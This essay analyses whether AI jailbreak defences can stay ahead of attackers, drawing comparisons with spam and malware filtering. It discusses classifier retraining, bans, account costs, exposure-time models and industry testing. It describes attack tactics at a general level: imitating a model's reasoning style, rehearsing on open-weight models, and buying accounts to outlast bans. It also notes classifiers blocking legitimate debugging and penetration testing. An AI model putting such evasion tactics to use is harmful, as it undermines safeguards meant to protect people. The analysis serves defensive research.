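A developer that learns of a new jailbreak can generate many variations of it and train a classifier to catch them. Alwin Peng and colleagues tested this in *Rapid Response* (2024). Given one example of each kind of attack, their best method cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240. It also worked against altered versions of those attacks, but much less well, cutting their success rate by a factor of about 15.

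Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later the US government imposed export controls, after learning that researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Because Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, it suspended the model for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and restored access on July 1.

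The 99% figure covers one technique and was measured after training on it, so it belongs on the diagonal of a cross-time table. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic argues that the original jailbreak was minor, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, blocking something of little use to an attacker took a model offline for almost three weeks and made it more annoying for programmers.

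OpenAI began repairing GPT-5.5 sooner, and updated its safeguards several times after the Institute reported a jailbreak. The repair is harder to assess because, according to The Decoder, the Institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

These safeguards depend on hearing about jailbreaks early. Bug bounties pay outsiders to report them, and Anthropic opened a HackerOne program for jailbreaks in Fable 5 and set up a team to watch for reports around the clock. Finders may have other uses for a jailbreak, so bounties probably work better on hobbyists and professionals than on criminals. Companies also look for malicious users and ban their accounts. A ban doesn't fix the jailbreak, but it hinders attackers who need thousands of failed attempts to find one, because each failure gives the company a chance to notice them. Mistaken bans also harm honest users.

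### Reading a trend from a few snapshots

Nearly everyone who has tested the same company's models over time reports improvement. FAR.AI found GPT-5's safeguards stronger than those of OpenAI's earlier o3 on requests about weapons of mass destruction, according to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. OpenAI's own tests showed better refusals in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* recounts that Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and has worked on such attacks for a decade, was fairly pessimistic about defenses until recently. They are unlikely to all be wrong about the direction, at least for the best-defended companies and the most dangerous requests.

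It is much less clear whether the improvement is continuing. Attacks took more than seven hours in 2025, about six in spring 2026 and "hours" that summer. These times are compatible with either a plateau or steady escalation, because they come from current attackers working against current defenders, and the attackers were improving too. Davies says his team built more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress. If the team became twice as fast in a year, an attack that took six hours in 2026 would have taken the 2025 team twelve. Flat success rates in Pahwa and colleagues' code experiment were likewise compatible with both settling and escalation.

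Repeating earlier tests would take little effort and help more than running new ones. The Institute could time how long its current team takes to jailbreak an old model, or rerun its saved jailbreaks on each release and record which ones stop working and later work again. Rerunning the jailbreaks would also be the first proper test for cycling in released models, and most of the material for it must already exist.

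But the series has gaps. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let the Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Testers also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. When a researcher claimed in June to have broken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information, according to SecurityWeek.

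In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a common severity rating for jailbreaks, modeled on the one security teams use for software flaws. It grades how much capability a jailbreak adds, how widely it applies and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Measurements of expert time would be more informative if testers also recorded these properties, since six hours spent on a jailbreak that unlocks everything is a much worse result for the defender than six hours on one that unlocks routine debugging.

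## What the record of filters predicts for refusal

Operators who keep retraining their spam filters and malware detectors stop a fairly steady share of attacks, even though attackers keep changing their methods. Whether refusal will follow the same course depends on how many of the conditions that made this possible also hold for jailbreaks. Several of them favor the developer of a language model more than they favored mail providers, but a single success is worth much more to a jailbreak attacker than to a spammer.

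### One success or millions

A spammer needs volume. The campaign that Kanich and colleagues measured earned less than $8 per million messages. Suppose filters had been letting a quarter of those messages through. A filter that blocked 99.9% would have cut deliveries by a factor of 250 and income to about three cents per million, which would ruin the business. A person who wants one dangerous answer can fail 999 times and still get it. If every try has an independent 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

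1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is about 63% for 1,000 tries.

Real tries don't all have the same chance of success. An average success rate of 0.1% might mean that every prompt works once in a thousand tries, or that one prompt in a thousand always works and the rest never do. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) allows for this by estimating the risk of each query in a test sample. The chance that *n* new queries include at least one above some risk threshold is 1 − (share of queries at or below the threshold)ⁿ. If one query in 10,000 is above the threshold, 1,000 queries have about a 10% chance of including at least one.

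Small tests are a poor guide to these rare failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used between 100 and 1,000 test queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 or more. For 10,000 queries, its better method had an average error, on a logarithmic scale, of 2.15 with 100 test queries and 1.29 with 1,000. Neither calculation accounts for an attacker who learns from each failure, so both probably understate the danger from such an attacker.

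Two other things help the defender. First, a dangerous project usually takes many answers. If each try had a 0.1% chance of getting one answer, someone who needed 20 would need about 20,000 tries on average, unless a universal jailbreak made the later answers easy to get. Second, jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse. Anthropic found that some methods cut a model's score on a test of advanced science questions from 74% to as low as 32%, where guessing would score 25%. Other methods lowered the score less, and the company expects attackers to find more of those.

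A successful jailbreak can also lose its value over time. Anthropic's draft severity scale compares what a jailbreak provides with the tools attackers already have. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that revealed it then would have rated as severe. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Refusal can therefore help even if it holds only for a limited time. The UK AI Security Institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time defenders have to prepare for a capability before attackers can use it cheaply. In late 2025 it put the gap between the best closed and open models at four to eight months. That is long enough to patch a lot of software, but probably too short to prepare for an engineered virus.

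### Bans, limits and the price of another account

Sending spam costs almost nothing, and malware authors can test their files without the defender noticing. Refusal has an advantage over spam and malware filters because attacking a hosted language model requires an account, and the company's servers record every attempt. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes months of attacks by British government testers on the company's safeguards against biological misuse. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak triggered so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost the account. The testers could continue because OpenAI had turned off bans for them.

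Suppose a company bans an account after 20 failed tries. The table shows how the chance of success depends on the number of accounts. The last column uses a price of $0.26 per account. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives this as the average price of passing a text-message check with a US phone number.

| Accounts | Tries | Chance of success at 0.1% per try | At 0.01% per try | Price of the accounts |
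|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 20 | 2% | 0.2% | $0.26 |
| **50** | 1,000 | 63% | 10% | $13 |
| **500** | 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | $130 |

A ban cuts a single-account attacker's chance from 63% to 2%, but the attacker can restore it by buying $13 worth of account verifications. The true price would be higher, because the Cambridge figures cover online platforms in general, and an AI company can also ask for a payment card or proof of identity. Bought verifications also often fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's phone numbers worked only 21% of the time, which would raise the $13 to about $62. At this success rate, bans would stop few attackers other than casual users.

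Account bans help much more when each attempt is less likely to work. In the January 2026 tests of its newer classifiers, Anthropic counted one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. If every attempt had that same chance of success, an attacker would lose about 9,900 accounts to bans for a 63% chance of succeeding. The accounts would cost only about $2,600 at $0.26 each, but managing them would be a serious operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes such an operation, a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that the company banned. Its customers included AI laboratories copying Claude's abilities, which had far more money than most people seeking a jailbreak.

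Query limits mainly delay attackers. With a limit of 50 messages a day, 1,000 tries take 20 days on one account, and the developer may fix the weakness before the attacker finds it. An attacker with 50 accounts can make the same 1,000 tries in less than a day.

A company can't ban people at the first warning. Nearly half of all email is spam, so a message that a good spam filter flags is probably spam. Jailbreak attempts are much rarer. If a classifier screened 10 million harmless exchanges and 100 malicious ones, it might catch every malicious one and wrongly flag 0.05% of the harmless ones, the rate Anthropic measured on real traffic. That would be 5,000 false warnings, so only about one warning in 50 would be genuine. The company has to wait for a pattern of warnings before it bans someone, and the attacker keeps trying in the meantime.

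Measures outside the model can raise the price of a new account. Verification costs an average of $4.93 in Japan, which the Cambridge team attributes to SIM card prices and photo ID rules. At that price, 50 accounts would cost about $247 instead of $13. However, a person who wants an answer collects no payments, so they don't depend on a handful of banks as spammers did. A ban also covers only one company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a banned influence operation came back and that a growing number of malicious users work with several companies' models.

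### What each side finds out

Someone who tries a jailbreak sees at once whether it worked. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic passes the request to a weaker model and tells the user. Honest users need that notice, but attackers can learn from it which layer to work on. Companies can hide other information. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that the company's own automated attacker reads the defending model's full reasoning, which outsiders never see. An antivirus company whose product runs on customers' computers can hide less.

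Attackers can get around some of this secrecy by practicing on other models. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the security company Gray Swan, discussed jailbreaks that were found on small open-weight models and worked directly on leading ones, according to CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*. Practicing on a downloaded model doesn't set off warnings or use up accounts.

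The developer will have trouble noticing successful jailbreaks. People who receive spam report it, but an attacker who gets a harmful answer has no reason to report it, and any victim may never learn that a language model was involved. The developer can still search its record of the conversation later if it knows what to look for.

Defenders can respond to a known jailbreak much faster than to malware, where antivirus verdicts take about a year to become stable. In *Rapid Response*, one example of each kind of attack was enough to block most others like it, although refusals of harmless requests generally rose. OpenAI fixed two flaws in its web agent within one business day of a report from US government testers. That attack combined ordinary software flaws with prompt injection, so the speed of the fix is weak evidence of how long retraining a model to refuse would take. An update to a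 hosted model also reaches every user at once. Open-weight models are harder to fix than any filter, because the developer can't recall or repair downloaded copies.

### The same request from different people

A spam filter can usually judge a message by its contents and sender, but the same request to a language model may be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. For example, a jailbreak led to Fable 5's suspension in June 2026, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed the report on the jailbreak, argued that the researchers had made ordinary defensive requests to repair faulty code. She wrote that this ability "cannot be removed without making the model worse at fixing bugs" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

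No classifier that reads only the request can solve this problem. Anthropic expects Fable 5 to keep blocking work such as authorized penetration testing until it has a better way to give access only to people it trusts. It already offers selected organizations a version of the model with fewer safeguards.

False alarms seem to be more common in refusal than in email filtering. Gmail reported in 2015 that less than 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's figure that Fable 5's safeguards step in during fewer than 5% of sessions. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a session can include many requests and some of the blocks are correct. When the safeguards do step in, the user still gets a weaker model's answer, which may be good enough. In fields like software security, where attackers and defenders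 do similar work, refusing the right requests is harder than filtering spam. It is probably easier when almost no honest user would make the request.

### How much of the time a model is exposed

A simple model shows how these differences combine. Suppose an attacker takes *D* days to find a new attack after the last one stops working, and the developer takes *T* days to notice and patch it. Each round lasts *T* + *D* days, so

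share of time exposed = *T* ÷ (*T* + *D*).

The numbers below are only an illustration.

| | Days to find an attack (*D*) | Days to patch it (*T*) | Share of time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human attackers** | 10 | 2 | 17% |
| **Automated search** | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| **Automated search and faster patching** | 1 | 0.2 | 17% |

The share of time exposed depends only on the ratio of *T* to *D*, much as in the example based on Facebook's response phases. If automation makes both sides ten times faster, that share stays the same.

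Published figures give a worse result. British testers needed about six hours to break GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's fastest documented repair took one business day. With *D* at a quarter of a day and *T* at one day, a model would be exposed 80% of the time. The figures come from different products, and most attackers are slower than government experts, so 80% is closer to a worst case than an estimate. But *T* also includes the time it takes to notice an attack. If somebody kept a jailbreak secret and used it for 60 days, a model that took ten days to break would be exposed 86% of the time.

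A developer can also retrain on a schedule, without waiting to detect an attack. This resembles FlipIt, a game by van Dijk and colleagues in which two players compete for control of a resource and neither immediately sees the other's moves (*QFlip*, 2019). *BG-FlipIn* (2025) uses a version in which both players move at regular intervals. If the developer retrains every 14 days and the attacker finds a new attack every 28, each attack will last seven days on average, and the model will be exposed a quarter of the time. This estimate is optimistic because a move in FlipIt always wins back control, whereas retraining may miss an attack that the developer doesn't know about.

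Whether 17% is tolerable depends on the harm. For harms that add up over time, such as scams or hijacked agents, a drop from 67% to 17% would prevent about three-quarters of the damage if attacks came at a steady rate. An endless contest could be acceptable for such harms, as it has been for email.

Someone who wants a single dangerous answer can wait for the next opening. An opening comes every 12 days in the table's first row and every 29 hours in the last, so the faster contest is worse for the defender even though the share of time exposed is the same. They can also try other companies' models. If five companies' models were each exposed 17% of the time, independently, at least one would be exposed 60% of the time.

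### Lasting robustness or a permanent race

The most optimistic statements come from the companies. OpenAI believes training against GPT-Red has started a "flywheel for safety", in which today's models make later ones more robust. Its main evidence is that GPT-Red's success rate fell with each release, mostly on prompt injection. Cunningham and colleagues say their layered classifiers provide "production-grade jailbreak robustness", and no tester had found a universal jailbreak against the system when they published.

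OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely ever to be completely solved. It expects that finding and fixing attacks faster will keep making them more expensive. Anthropic considers full robustness "probably impossible", and in its statement on the June suspension it said that someone would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. It aims to keep most jailbreaks narrow and to find the serious ones before criminals do. This would be the kind of robustness Gmail's filters have, which lasts only as long as defenders keep working on it.

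Davies, whose team has broken every system it tested, thinks defenders are "a long way from cracking it" and expects attacks to become more complex. Willison replied that "99% is a failing grade" in application security when Anthropic reported in 2025 that about a tenth of prompt injections still got past one model's safeguards.

Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell give a technical reason to expect a permanent race. In research from June 2026 that Willison summarizes, they found that models judge who wrote a text partly by its style. Some attacks work by imitating the model's own reasoning. When the researchers reworded these attacks to look less like reasoning but mean the same to a human reader, average success fell from 61% to 10%. They expect "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models learn to recognize the true source of a text.

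OpenAI's results are some evidence against this view, since GPT-5.6 Sol resists most of the attacks that imitate reasoning, which almost always worked on GPT-5.1. But the model may have learned only to reject the style of those attacks. Testing it with imitations in styles absent from its training would help settle the disagreement.

### Predictions that could fail

If refusal follows the same pattern as filters, the effort needed to attack a model should jump when defenders add a new kind of safeguard and stay roughly level in between for attackers who keep improving. Spam became much harder to send when providers began to judge senders as well as messages, and the time needed for biological jailbreaks rose sharply after companies added new layers of defense. The prediction would be wrong if the time experts need for a jailbreak rose steadily over a year or two with no new kind of safeguard,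 or if new layers made no lasting difference.

Old attacks should come back when developers stop training on them. The 2009 release of SpamAssassin missed almost all of one old group of spam, and in Zhou and colleagues' experiment one model became slightly more vulnerable to attacks it had learned to resist. To test this, a developer could leave a random half of its old jailbreaks out of training for several releases. If the model still resisted the omitted half as well as the other half, the worry about cycling would look exaggerated.

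The gains should also stay narrow. In Davies's tests, strong protection against biological misuse did not extend to other harms, and GPT-5.6's progress on prompt injection did not carry over to refusals. A good test of this would be requests that companies put little effort into blocking, such as web scraping and cheating in games, which Anthropic places outside the scope of its cybersecurity classifiers. If models became much harder to jailbreak on such requests without training or filters aimed at them, they would be learning something more general than the filters did.

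Finally, a safeguard that nobody updates should become less effective over time. Spam filters trained on mail only a few weeks out of date did much worse than current ones. A company could test whether the same happens with refusal by keeping a year-old classifier, never deploying it again, and running it privately on newly discovered jailbreaks. If it blocked nearly as many as the current classifier, the record of spam and malware would be a poor guide to refusal.
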